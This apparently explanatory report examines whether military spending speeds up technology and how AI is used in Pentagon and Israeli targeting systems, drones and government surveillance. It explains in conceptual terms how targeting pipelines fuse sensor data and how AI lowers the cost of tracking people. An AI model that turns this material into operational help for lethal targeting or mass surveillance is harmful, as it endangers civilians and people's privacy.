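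All three counts are defensible, but the largest is more than eight times the smallest. A government can choose the broad count to look advanced or the strict one to reassure its rivals. The $112.1 billion figure includes shipping containers, so in a security dilemma, a rival that reads it all as spending on autonomous weapons may respond to an overstated threat.

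## Historical and statistical studies of whether military money speeds up technology

Budgets show what governments want to buy, but not whether the spending speeds up technology. Supporters of military research point to jet engines, radar, GPS and the internet, all of which found large civilian uses. Critics reply that the same engineers would have invented something else, and that secrecy keeps much military work from people who could build on it. Both sides can find examples, so economists have compared firms, industries or places that received military money with similar ones that did not.

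Military money can affect technology in five ways. It can fund research that firms might not otherwise do, and it can guarantee them a customer if the work succeeds. Governments also hold data, such as surveillance video, that firms can use to train software. Secrecy stops other people from using the results. Whoever pays also influences the direction of research, which can speed up one technology while slowing another.

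### Research funding

When a government pays for research, firms may do less of their own. Economists call this crowding out, and it happens when public projects take people or equipment that private projects need. If the number of aerospace engineers is fixed, a new missile programme can hire them only by taking them from other work, such as designing airliners. But public money can also lead firms to spend more on research. It may pay for a laboratory that a firm later uses for other projects, or support a firm that cannot borrow, and one firm's discoveries may help its competitors.

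In *The Intellectual Spoils of War*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) tested which effect is stronger, using data on 26 industries in 26 mostly rich countries from 1987 to 2009. Simply comparing public and private research would mislead, because governments may favour growing industries or rescue shrinking ones. Defence budgets help because they often change for reasons unrelated to any industry's prospects, such as the end of the Cold War or the attacks of 11 September 2001. These changes affect aerospace far more than textiles. Moretti and colleagues therefore predicted each industry's defence research funding from the national total and the industry's usual share, then measured how private research responded when public funding moved with that prediction.

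Their preferred estimate, from a 2020 revision, is an elasticity of 0.518, which means that a 10 percent rise in government-funded research in an industry leads firms there to spend about 5 percent more of their own money on research the following year. In the American aerospace industry in 2002, the government paid for $4,306 million of research and firms paid for $5,349 million. A 10 percent rise in the public amount is $431 million, and the estimate implies that firms would add $277 million, or 64 cents for each extra public dollar. In an average industry, the same elasticity implies roughly $6 of private research for each extra public dollar, because private research there is much larger relative to public research.

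This result is easy to overstate because the 10 percent refers to all government-funded research that firms carry out, and defence is only part of that. In the same data, a 10 percent rise in predicted defence research raised total public funding by only about 1 percent, which would raise private research by about half a percent. The effect is probably larger in the United States, where defence makes up more than half of public research. The estimate has also changed between versions. The think tank ITIF (2019) reported 4.3 percent from the first draft, and one variant in the 2020 revision, with more flexible national trends, gives almost 8 percent.

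Moretti and colleagues also compared about 12,500 French firms with themselves before and after they received public research money. A 10 percent rise in a firm's subsidy increased its own research spending by 1.2 percent, or about €0.85 for each public euro. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a decrease of about €0.12 to an increase of about €1.80. The French data therefore do not prove that firms spend more of their own money, but they make it unlikely that public money displaces private money one for one.

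Higher spending might only mean higher salaries for the same scientists. In the simpler comparisons, the number of research workers rose more than their pay did, which suggests that firms hired more researchers, but most of the estimates that rely on defence budgets are too imprecise to confirm this. Firms might also have been preparing for larger weapons orders rather than responding to research money. Moretti and colleagues found that ordinary military purchases and military wages did not predict private research, which counts against this explanation, although they say they cannot completely rule it out.

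A large increase in research may also speed up progress only slightly. American defence research grew by a third between 2001 and 2004, and Moretti and colleagues estimate that this raised annual productivity growth by about 0.005 percentage points. At that rate, the extra growth would take around 200 years to make the economy 1 percent more productive. Productivity statistics can miss a technology that takes decades to spread, as the internet did, but the estimate is still a reason not to judge results by the size of research budgets.

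The Second World War was the largest historical experiment. Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat studied the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which organised much of the American research effort, by comparing technologies and places that received more of this research with ones that received less. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, reports that their work suggests the war gave rise to new firms and industries, especially among those involved in the research effort. The agency presumably chose contractors that were already strong, so some of their later success might have come anyway. American patenting also fell by nearly half by 1943, as people and materials went into fighting and war production, and a study of the war's beneficiaries can miss this loss.

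### Guaranteed demand

A firm may invest in a technology because it expects the armed forces to buy it. The US Air Force provided a good test of this in 2018, when it began running open competitions for small research projects alongside its conventional ones. The conventional competitions asked for something specific, such as a conductive coating to replace the silver paint on advanced aircraft, while the open ones let firms propose anything they thought the Air Force might need.

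*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) studied 2,283 firms that applied to the programme between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award from it. Three evaluators scored each proposal, and the score needed to win depended on how much money was available. Firms just above the cut-off were probably very similar to those just below it, so later differences between the two groups are likely to come from the award.

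| Outcome by early 2023 | Effect of winning an open award | Size relative to the sample average | Effect of winning a conventional award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon contract outside the programme | +11.4 percentage points | 69% | No positive effect |
| Venture capital investment | +12 points | 178% | No positive effect |
| A patent | +8.9 points | 79% | No positive effect |
| A patent that draws on an unusually wide range of fields | +7 points | 194% | No positive effect |
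| More awards from the same programme | No effect | – | More likely |

An open award was worth only about $50,000, compared with $150,000 for a conventional one, so the cash alone is unlikely to explain these results. Howell and colleagues think that firms and their investors were responding to the chance of larger contracts. The defence firm Anduril won its first government contract through an open competition in 2019, and had obtained at least $756 million in military contracts by 2023. Anduril is an exceptional case and isn't evidence of what a typical award achieves, but its growth shows why an investor might care about a $50,000 award.

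Open competitions attracted younger firms and more firms from places such as Silicon Valley, and these firms might have succeeded more often under any rules. But open awards also helped firms that had previously applied to conventional competitions, and conventional awards led to more patents when the Air Force's request was less specific. Both findings suggest that the freedom to propose an idea matters in itself.

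The study is less informative about total innovation. If an investor chooses the firm that won over the one that just missed, the winner gains but the country has no more venture capital than before. The awards were also small, and none of the projects was classified. Rathje worked for the Air Force, and Howell served as an unpaid government employee to do the research. Those ties to the Pentagon are a reason to look closely at the method. It is unusually strong, because evaluators could not easily move a particular firm across the cut-off.

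### Government data

In some fields, governments hold far more data than private firms. China's public security agencies, for example, film people's faces with large networks of street cameras. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2022), Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman asked whether Chinese face-recognition firms that gained access to such data later made better products for civilian customers. They identified 7,837 firms, of which 1,095 had won at least one contract from a public security agency. One contract in Heilongjiang province required a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images.

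Government contracts also bring money, prestige and political connections, so a firm might grow after winning one even if the data were useless. To separate these effects, Beraja and colleagues compared contracts from areas with many surveillance cameras per person to contracts from areas with few. Both groups of firms gained a police customer, but only the first group gained access to a lot of video. Within three years, those firms had released about two more commercial software products than the others. They also released more software for the government, so the police work did not simply take programmers away from civilian projects.

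The two groups of firms had released new software at similar rates before their contracts, which makes the comparison more convincing. Areas with many cameras may still differ in other ways, such as wealth, but Beraja and colleagues tested and rejected several alternative explanations, including access to capital and local political connections. Their measure of innovation counts registered products and major upgrades but not how much each one earned, and the program that sorted products by type of customer was right only about 72 percent of the time. The comparison also does not show whether the firms expanded the market or took sales from competitors that lacked the data.

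The finding should carry over to military AI where soldiers and civilians need software to do the same thing. Shops and police forces both want to match faces across cameras, but few civilian customers need to recognise a camouflaged tank. Developers may also be unable to reuse classified data. They can still learn how to manage huge datasets, and Beraja and colleagues found that firms with data-rich contracts also released more software for storing and transmitting data.

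### The costs of secrecy

A company that invents something for the armed forces may not be able to sell it to anyone else. During the Second World War, the US patent office issued secrecy orders for more than 11,000 inventions, about one in every 25 patent applications. While an order lasted, the inventor could not publish the work or obtain a patent, and breaking it could lead to prison. The government lifted nearly all of the orders on 30 November 1945.

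Gross used this episode to measure the harm done by secrecy. All the firms in his main comparison had received at least one secrecy order, but some had most of their wartime patent applications in a field ordered secret and others only a few. The more heavily affected firms were more likely to stop patenting in those fields, and the difference lasted until at least 1960. Most of the difference came from small firms and firms without a wartime research contract, which had lost their civilian market and had no government customer to replace it.

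Secrecy also delayed sales, at least at Du Pont, the largest American chemical manufacturer. Gross took 572 new chemical terms from wartime patents and searched for them in the company's product catalogues. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the catalogues of 1944 and 1946, but by 1949 they were as common as the terms from other patents.

Patent secrecy left other inventors with less to build on. In Gross's 2019 draft, as described in ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019), secret patents filed in 1945 received 15 percent more citations from later patents than secret patents filed in 1940 did. Inventions from 1940 usually stayed secret for years, while those from 1945 stayed secret for months. Officials chose important inventions to keep secret, so comparing secret patents with ordinary ones would have hidden the loss.

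Patents are an imperfect record of invention because a firm that stops patenting may continue its research in private. Gross doubts that this explains his results, because large firms should then have reacted most, and they reacted least. He also found that the policy kept inventions secret as intended, since new technical terms from secret patents seldom appeared in other patents or in books until the war ended. A government could reasonably accept slower innovation to keep radar designs from Germany.

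The wartime comparison fits AI best where researchers would otherwise publish. Frontier developers already keep many details of their models secret for commercial reasons, so a military secrecy rule would withhold less from their competitors than it withheld from chemists in 1942. It would do more harm in universities, where researchers depend on one another's published methods.

### The direction of research

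Armed forces can change what engineers work on even if the total amount of research stays the same. The Air Force's conventional competitions did this deliberately by specifying the product. In China, the police did it by paying for face recognition. Beraja and colleagues warned in a 2021 draft that a surveillance state's demand for AI may promote growth while distorting innovation and crowding out other work. The process may also reinforce itself. According to the abstract of *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues found that local unrest in China led the authorities to buy more face-recognition AI, and they argue that these purchases stimulate further innovation.

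The Pentagon influenced the direction of AI for decades as the field's main funder, when AI had few commercial uses. DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, which began in 1983 and spent roughly $1 billion over ten years, tried to turn laboratory research into military machines. Its planned demonstrations included a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. The programme did not achieve the broad machine intelligence that its planners wanted.

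This history is poor evidence of whether DARPA sped up AI, because we cannot observe how the field would have developed without its funding. Early support may have kept the field alive until private money arrived, but it may also have drawn researchers into methods that turned out to be dead ends.

The claim that the Gulf War logistics planner paid back thirty years of DARPA's AI spending comes from a 2002 article that Gross cites, published more than ten years after the war. Gross gives no dollar amount for either the savings or the spending. Checking the claim would require records of what the planner changed and an estimate of what the older methods would have cost. Without them, the claim should count for little. Confirming the savings would show that the software was worth its price, but it would not show that military money sped up AI, because airlines and delivery companies also had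 strong reasons to pay for better planning software.

### Whether military spending slows growth

Military research is a small part of military spending. Science and technology account for less than 2 percent of the Pentagon's budget request for 2027. A country could therefore gain from defence research and still lose overall if the rest of the military budget takes money that would have built factories or roads.

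Chakraborty (2026), in *The Economics of War*, combines the two effects in one equation. If *m* is the share of national income that goes to the military, the long-run growth rate is

*g* = −0.05 + 0.06 × (1 − *m*) × (1 + 5*m* − 60*m*²).

The −0.05 is the 5 percent of machinery and buildings that wears out each year. The term (1 − *m*) is the share of income left for civilian use, so it falls as military spending rises. The last bracket represents productivity, which at first rises because military research produces useful technology, then falls because of secrecy and misused talent.

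In the model, the economy grows by 1 percent a year with no military spending. Growth peaks at about 1.4 percent when military spending is 3.2 percent of national income, and falls to about 0.6 percent when spending reaches 8 percent. But Chakraborty chose the numbers 5 and 60 to produce a curve of this shape and did not estimate them from data. Replacing the 60 with 30 would move the peak to a military share of about 6.2 percent. The model shows how military spending could both help and harm growth, but it cannot be used to judge whether any country spends too much.

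Chakraborty notes that statistical studies of military spending and growth often give fragile results that depend on context. This is unsurprising, since rich countries can afford larger armies and wars damage economies directly. The findings on defence research are more reliable because they concern a narrower kind of spending and use budget changes that had little to do with the economy. They do not contradict the argument that a large army slows growth, because most military spending does not go to research.

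### Frontier models

None of these studies covers frontier AI models, and the strongest estimate cannot simply be applied to them. Private investment in AI was more than $109 billion in 2024, and the Pentagon's request for AI research in 2027 is $2.2 billion. If that estimate, an elasticity of 0.518, applied to AI, a 10 percent increase in the Pentagon's request ($220 million) would lead private investors to add about $5.6 billion. A return of more than $25 in private investment for each public dollar is hard to believe. The main problem is that the estimate comes from industries where governments funded a much larger share of the work, though investment also differs from research spending.

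The reasons public money encouraged private research also apply less well to frontier developers. These companies can raise billions from investors, so they seldom need a government grant to start a project, and they already own the expensive computers. But the newer defence firms have difficulty raising money before they have a customer, so the Air Force results may be a good guide for them. Military money therefore seems more likely to speed up the adaptation of AI for drones, targeting and logistics than the development of the underlying general models.

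Crowding out is more plausible in AI than in most of the industries that Moretti and colleagues studied, because leading AI specialists are scarce. Suppose that 1,000 people know how to lead the training of a frontier model and the armed forces hire 50 of them. Civilian developers then lose 5 percent of their leading specialists. Higher salaries will attract more students, but those students will need years of training and experience before they can replace the specialists who left.

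Advanced chips are also scarce, and a factory takes years to build. Until new factories open, each processor the Pentagon buys leaves one fewer for other buyers. The effect would probably be small, because the Pentagon's planned spending on computing is a tiny fraction of what the largest technology companies invest. In the longer run, reliable military orders could persuade manufacturers to expand. The Pentagon could also use its chips to run existing models, which would add little to research.

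Spending at the levels the Pentagon has requested would therefore do little to speed up frontier AI. Military data could help more if it includes something developers cannot get elsewhere, such as detailed records of how experts plan complicated operations or defend networks. This is perhaps most likely in software security, because military and civilian systems share many of the same programs.

Any gains might also reach other countries. Moretti and colleagues found that public research in one country raised private research in the same industry elsewhere, especially in countries with similar technology. They studied mostly allied countries, and their data end in 2009, so the result is weak evidence about whether American military research would help Chinese developers. Secrecy would limit spillovers to other countries, but also within the United States.

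### Whether change needs a crisis

Gross thinks AI may not transform how armies fight until a crisis forces them to reorganise. Connecting thousands of sensors, weapons and people is harder than inventing any single sensor or weapon, and large organisations resist changes that affect everyone at once. The US Army's Future Combat Systems and the Coast Guard's Deepwater programme tried to build connected "systems of systems", but both failed because they were too complex.

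In a crisis, failure would do so much harm that governments will pay for several attempts at the same problem, which would look wasteful in ordinary times. A crisis can also bring researchers, manufacturers and users into one effort. Gross gives radar, the atomic bomb and Covid-19 vaccines as examples. During the Second World War, the United States overtook Germany as the leader in military technology. The economist Vernon Ruttan went further and argued that a major war or the threat of one is necessary to mobilise enough resources.

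However, these examples are all successes, and a fair test would also include crises that produced no important technology. The vaccines also show that the crisis need not be a war. Some historians, including Alan Milward, have argued that wars slow technology because armies prefer weapons they already know how to build and use. The fall in American patenting during the Second World War fits that view, although patents are a poor measure of progress when the most important inventions are secret and most engineers are busy with production.

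If Ruttan's claim is about invention, recent AI is a strong counterexample, because private companies developed frontier models in peacetime, mainly for civilian customers. Gross's claim holds up better because it is only about how armies organise themselves. But the Air Force changed its research competitions without a major war, and in 2022 Congress required the rest of the Pentagon to hold open competitions too. That was a modest reform of a small programme, though, and replacing crewed aircraft with swarms would threaten many more careers.

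Gross stresses that wartime crash programmes relied on existing science, skilled people and factories. In AI, private companies now have most of these, so a government in a crisis would have to hire, buy or commandeer them. It could move a large share of the country's AI engineers and chips to military work within months, but it could not train many new engineers or make many more chips in that time. The fastest gains in military AI would therefore probably slow civilian AI.

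## Observation of intelligence and targeting systems in use

Targeting software is one of the clearest cases of armies adapting AI to their own work. Most public knowledge of it comes from officers who use it, companies that sell it and journalists who interview both. The journalist Katrina Manson, who wrote a history of Project Maven, told The Wire China that people had been arguing about AI on the battlefield without public examples of how algorithms perform in war or how operators use them.

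### How a targeting system works

The Pentagon's main targeting tool is the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that grew out of Project Maven. *Building the Tech Coalition*, a CSET study (Probasco, 2024), lists the steps the system's users practise. They find possible targets, identify and locate them, discard any they may not lawfully attack, rank the rest, assign each to a unit that can hit it, and fire.

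The software combines several kinds of data because, when targets are rare, even a small error rate in classifying images can produce more false alerts than true ones. In a hypothetical case, a satellite photographs 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers, and an image classifier flags vehicles that score above a set level. If it flags 90 of the launchers and 1 percent of the other 9,900 vehicles, it raises 189 alerts, of which 99 are false.

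The next step, called fusion, compares the alerts with other data, such as radio signals. If 80 percent of launchers send a particular signal and 5 percent of other vehicles do, keeping only the alerts that match the signal leaves 72 launchers and about 5 other vehicles. The list is far more accurate, but it has lost 18 launchers. This works only if the two sources make their mistakes independently. If both relied on a label that an analyst gave the site ten years ago, their agreement would prove little.

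The software then ranks the targets and suggests how to attack them. The Zambian Observer's *Targeting at “Machine Speed”* summarises a Washington Post report on this step. Three people familiar with the matter told the Post that Maven takes account of ammunition stocks and of how each weapon has performed against similar targets. They said it also assesses the legal grounds for a strike before a person sees the option.

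Finally, a person approves or rejects the strike. By then the software has excluded most of the vehicles and ranked the rest, so the person's decision covers only a small part of the process.

### Project Maven since 2017

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, set up the Maven team in 2017, and Marine colonel Drew Cukor ran it. Analysts were searching drone video frame by frame for objects that might appear only for a moment, and Maven was supposed to find them automatically. Google was the first AI contractor. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) recounts that more than 3,000 Google employees signed a protest letter in 2018 and that Google let the contract expire. Palantir, a data-analysis company, now supplies the software that users see.

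Maven's algorithms reached Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars that draws on Manson's book. In 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that the American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor said that he and his two friends were farm workers on their way home. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If his account is true, Maven detected the vehicle correctly, but the detection could not show who was in it.

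Shabibi found that civilian harm in Somalia rose after Maven's introduction and saw no evidence that the software had reduced it. This counts against claims that AI made those strikes safer. It does not show that AI caused the increase, because the Trump administration also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, and the number of strikes that Maven aided is still secret.

Even the armed forces may not know afterwards what AI contributed to a strike. In February 2024 a technology official at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said computer vision had helped find targets for a series of strikes in Iraq. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. But Central Command said it "did not know" what part AI had played in the strikes, according to The Independent's *'We want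 to use it for everything'* (2026). Without a record of which strikes used the software, nobody can calculate how often it leads to mistakes.

Maven has spread quickly. James Mazol, a Pentagon official, said in a speech that it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In 2025, the Pentagon raised the system's contract ceiling to more than $1 billion. In March 2026, it ordered officials to turn Maven into a formal programme, which usually brings steadier funding.

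### Twenty people in place of two thousand

From 2020 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice, developed the Maven Smart System through exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The exercises progressed from simple simulations to live fire at practice targets. In the best-known claim about Maven, Probasco reports that the corps, with about 20 people in its targeting cell, could match the cell that handled urgent targets during the American campaign in Iraq that began in 2003. That cell had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in US military history.

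Between June 2023 and February 2024, Probasco's team interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors, and watched one development exercise. The interviewees are anonymous, and she left out details of the system because soldiers were still using it. She wanted to learn how the Pentagon had managed to build the software, not to measure how well it worked, so her study does not report how many targets either cell handled, how long each took or how many mistakes each made.

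The comparison also leaves out contractors. At least 21 companies helped build the system, and some of their engineers worked next to the soldiers in exercises and on deployments. The 2,000 staff in Iraq were also fighting a real war, in which targets moved, hid and shot back.

The same study contains evidence that the software was useful but uneven. Changes in the weather made one algorithm less accurate, and soldiers switched algorithms off when they noticed a drop in accuracy. Brigadier General John Cogbill, the corps's deputy commander, gave Maven a "C", according to AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps' 'Tricky' AI Journey*. Because his own unit built the system, this modest grade is more credible than praise would be.

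Journalists have since made the claim stronger. Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*, a Bulgarian article based on American newspaper reports, states that the software reduced weeks of work by 2,000 analysts to a few hours for about 20 people. Probasco compared two targeting cells and did not mention weeks of work. Her finding supports a large saving in labour, but not a general hundred-to-one ratio for intelligence work.

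Army leaders hope that units will eventually make 1,000 decisions an hour about whether to attack or dismiss a target. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

### Israel's systems in Gaza

Lavender is an Israeli army program that marks individual people as suspected militants. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers described it to the Israeli magazine +972, which published their account in April 2024. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza, and that the army knew it was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. One officer described spending about 20 seconds reviewing each person, mainly to check that the target was a man.

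The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine every target independently. The army's account conflicts with that of six officers with direct experience, mostly over what the analysts did in practice, and the army has not published records that would settle this. The officers' testimony is serious evidence, but they may have seen only part of the process.

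The officers' error figure for Lavender meant that one in ten of the people it marked were the wrong people. That would be about 3,700 out of 37,000, though the number depends on whom the army counted as a militant. Later articles often misstate the figure. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained*, for example, gives Lavender a "10% false positive rate". Strictly, that would mean the program wrongly marks one in ten of the people who are not militants, or roughly 200,000 people in a territory of about two million.

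A second Israeli system, the Gospel, proposes buildings and other sites as targets. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli army until January 2023, said that it produced 100 targets a day, whereas analysts had once found 50 a year in Gaza. His figure does not show how many of the targets were worth attacking.

### The campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, with Maven in heavy use. Most published figures are target counts. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) gives the Washington Post's number for the first day, and NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* covers the first week.

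| Period | Targets hit | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| First 12 hours | About 900 strikes | Journalists (NDTV) |
| First 24 hours | About 1,000 | Journalists (The Washington Post, cited by Georgia Tech) |
| First six days | More than 2,000 | Journalists (NDTV) |
| By the third week | More than 6,000 | US Central Command, cited by Money.bg |
| After three weeks | 300 to 500 a day | A think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cited by Newsmax |
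| First 38 days | 13,000 | Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, quoted by Harper |

These figures are roughly consistent with one another, and Stanley's total averages 342 targets a day. But they count the targets the armed forces hit, not the targets Maven found. People had probably chosen many of the first day's targets, such as air bases, long before the war. The pace of strikes in later weeks is better evidence of what the software contributed, though that pace also depends on how many aircraft and missiles were available.

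Claims about speed are harder to use. Republic World reports that targeting information that once took 12 hours now takes less than a minute, while NDTV describes a fall from as much as 72 hours to a few hours. Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, which sells the software, describes a fall from hours to seconds. These figures may cover different parts of the process. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed. A Central Command spokesman said only that AI "helps soldiers make smarter decisions faster".

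Accounts also differ on the role of Anthropic's Claude, which was part of Maven during the campaign despite the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Newsmax describes it as a way for users to query Maven in ordinary language. Money.bg reports that Claude itself recommended targets, supplied coordinates and set priorities, in which case its mistakes could put the wrong building on the target list.

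The worst known error of the campaign was an attack on a primary school in Minab, southern Iran, which killed more than 165 people, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. A preliminary Pentagon investigation found that an American Tomahawk missile had probably hit the school. People familiar with the findings said the strike used outdated coordinates from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Public satellite images show that a wall had separated the school from the neighbouring military site since about 2017, and that bright murals covered the school's walls.

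*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) quotes a Ukrainian drone developer who saw the strike as an example of a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The developer may be right, but nobody has shown publicly that Maven proposed the school as a target. Old coordinates could also have misled a planner using a paper map. Software makes such an error more dangerous because it uses the same outdated database for thousands of targets, at a pace that leaves people less time to notice the mistake.

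The campaign did not produce a quick victory. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that nearly nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and the few oil tankers that entered the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Identifying targets cheaply is also less useful to an army that runs short of missiles, and Stanley said the Pentagon was very good at the tactical uses of AI but had trouble organising supplies for a war that lasts months.

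### How much checking an army can afford

If software proposes 1,000 targets a day and a person spends 20 minutes reviewing each, the reviews take about 333 hours. The table shows the hours for different reviews and the number of people needed if each works ten hours a day. Its first column of results uses the average pace of the Iran campaign.

| Time per review | 342 targets a day | 1,000 targets a day |
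|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 2 hours (1 person) | 6 hours (1 person) |
| 20 minutes | 114 hours (12 people) | 333 hours (34 people) |
| 2 hours | 684 hours (69 people) | 2,000 hours (200 people) |

A high number of strikes does not prove that nobody checked them. Twelve people could have given every target in Iran a 20-minute review. The real workload would be larger, because reviewers must also look at the targets they reject. If they rejected two for every one they approved, the work would take 35 people instead of 12. Some checks also can't be hurried, such as finding out whether families sleep in a building, which may take days of watching it.

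Reviewers' time becomes the scarce input, as Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument about prediction and judgement implies. Reviewers need training and access to secret intelligence, so an army can't quickly add more of them. Money is a smaller obstacle, since 333 hours of review at $100 an hour cost $33,300, far less than one Tomahawk missile.

The sources reviewers check matter as much as the time they take. In Minab, a reviewer might have spent 20 minutes comparing the coordinates with the official database and found a perfect match, when they might have seen the murals within 20 seconds by looking at a recent satellite image.

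Some evidence suggests that the Pentagon has neglected this kind of work, although it concerns the oversight of AI projects and not the approval of strikes. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, found that the Pentagon's responsible AI division had filled only 3 of its 10 posts by February 2026. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in its plan were unfinished (Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026)). The auditors also questioned officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment (KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026)). Ten projects are too few to represent the whole department, and some were at an early stage, but these officials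 are the people most likely to know.

### Office assistants

Far more people in the Pentagon use AI for office work than for targeting. Stanley said perhaps 80,000 people in the department used AI before the GenAI.mil portal opened, and that up to 2 million now use the portal each week (MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*). About 3 million military and civilian staff have access (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*).

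| Date in 2026 | Reported users | Source |
|---|---|---|
| June | 1.5 million | Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* |
| July | Almost 1.7 million | Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* |
| September | More than 2 million in one week | Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* |
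| September | About half a million "power users" | Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* |

All these figures appear to come from the Pentagon, which wants to show that the portal is a success. They also count different things. Constantin calls the 1.5 million "daily users", which is hard to believe when officials later boasted of 2 million in a week. Someone who asks a single question in a week counts as a weekly user, so the half a million power users are probably a better guide to how many people depend on the tools, although "power user" has no standard meaning.

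*Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes officials encouraging staff to use the portal even for reports to Congress. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon team that made the tools, says one cut a cybersecurity task from 100 hours to 15 and another cut a reporting process from 20 minutes to 90 seconds. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports his figures without independent tests, and they don't show whether the results were as good. If someone spends ten minutes checking a report produced in 90 seconds, the time saved falls from 18.5 minutes to 8.5.

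### What it costs to follow a person

Governments can use similar tools on their own citizens. Police could always follow a suspect, but the expense forced them to choose whom to follow. In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (2014), Bankston and Soltani tried to measure how far that expense had fallen in the United States. They were responding to *United States v. Jones*, a Supreme Court case in which police had used a GPS device to track a man for 28 days.

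Gizmodo's *It's Insanely Cheap for Cops to Track Your Cell Phone* reports estimates ranging from $0.04 an hour for tracking a mobile phone to $275 an hour for secretly following a person by car. Phone tracking could also cost about $5 an hour, the figure in The Verge Today's *Cellphone surveillance costs $5 per hour, according to report*. At these rates, round-the-clock tracking for 28 days would cost about $185,000 by car and either $27 or $3,360 by phone. The National Interest's *The Shrinking Price of Mass Surveillance* notes that the cost per person approaches zero as police track more people.

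These prices are old and cover only the collection of a person's location. Sorting the data was still the bottleneck, since a police force could store the movements of a million phones but lack the staff to study more than a few hundred.

### Reading data that governments already hold

AI mainly reduces the time people spend reviewing material. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, the FBI gathered "thousands of hours" of video (Oliver and Kugler, 2022). One person watching 2,000 hours a year would need two and a half years to watch 5,000 hours. Software can search the same footage for a face or a red jacket, and people can then check the matches.

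An invented example shows how this changes the total cost. A police force tracks 1,000 phones for 30 days at $0.04 an hour per phone, which costs $28,800. Analysts paid $50 an hour spend half an hour a day on each person's movements, which adds $750,000. If software reads each daily record for 10 cents instead, that part costs $3,000. If the software flags 1 percent of the 30,000 records and analysts spend half an hour checking each one, the checks add $7,500. The total falls from $778,800 to $39,300, although collecting the data costs the same. Skipping the checks would save only $7,500, and the force would act on every false alarm.

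AI also makes it cheaper to link records. Garrett Lee, who sells security products for the technology company Broadcom, gives a military example. An AI system with access to maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment records and deployment plans could work out which units will soon be least ready to fight, even if no single document contains that assessment. The same technique works on people. If a phone is at one address every night and at one office every weekday, it probably belongs to someone who can be identified from other records. Location data showing the phone at a clinic, a mosque or a union meeting then reveals unrecorded facts about that person.

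Phone apps collect location data for advertising, and brokers sell it to government agencies as well as companies. In 2018 the US Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of location records from a phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator in 2021 that it did not believe it needed a warrant for location data it bought.

*The Cost of Surveillance* (Soltani, 2014) describes a legal test under which a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it makes surveillance at least ten times cheaper. Phone tracking would easily fail this test, and so would the software in the invented example if courts applied the test to reading as well as collecting. But two successive techniques that each cut the cost to a fifth might both pass if courts compared each one only with the one before it, even though together they would make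 surveillance 25 times cheaper.

*Search and Seizure Budgets* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, 2023) proposes a limit on the number of searches and seizures that police may carry out in a given period. Police would again have to choose which searches to make, whatever the technology costs. It is hard to decide what counts as one search, because a single query to a linked database can search the records of a million people. If the budget counted that query as one search, it would restrain officers who go door to door but hardly affect those who use AI.

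## Observation of drones, interceptors and soldiers in recent wars

Targeting software such as Maven helps a headquarters decide what to strike. Much of the AI used at the front in Ukraine has a smaller role, inside drones that cost about $500 each. The effect of this AI should be easier to measure, because most drone flights end in a clear hit or miss.

### The last 500 metres

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small aircraft, usually with four propellers, that carries an explosive charge. Its pilot wears goggles that show the view from its camera, and flies it into the target. The video and the pilot's commands travel by radio. When the drone is near the ground, hills and buildings block the signal and enemy jammers may be close, so pilots often lose control in the final seconds of the flight.

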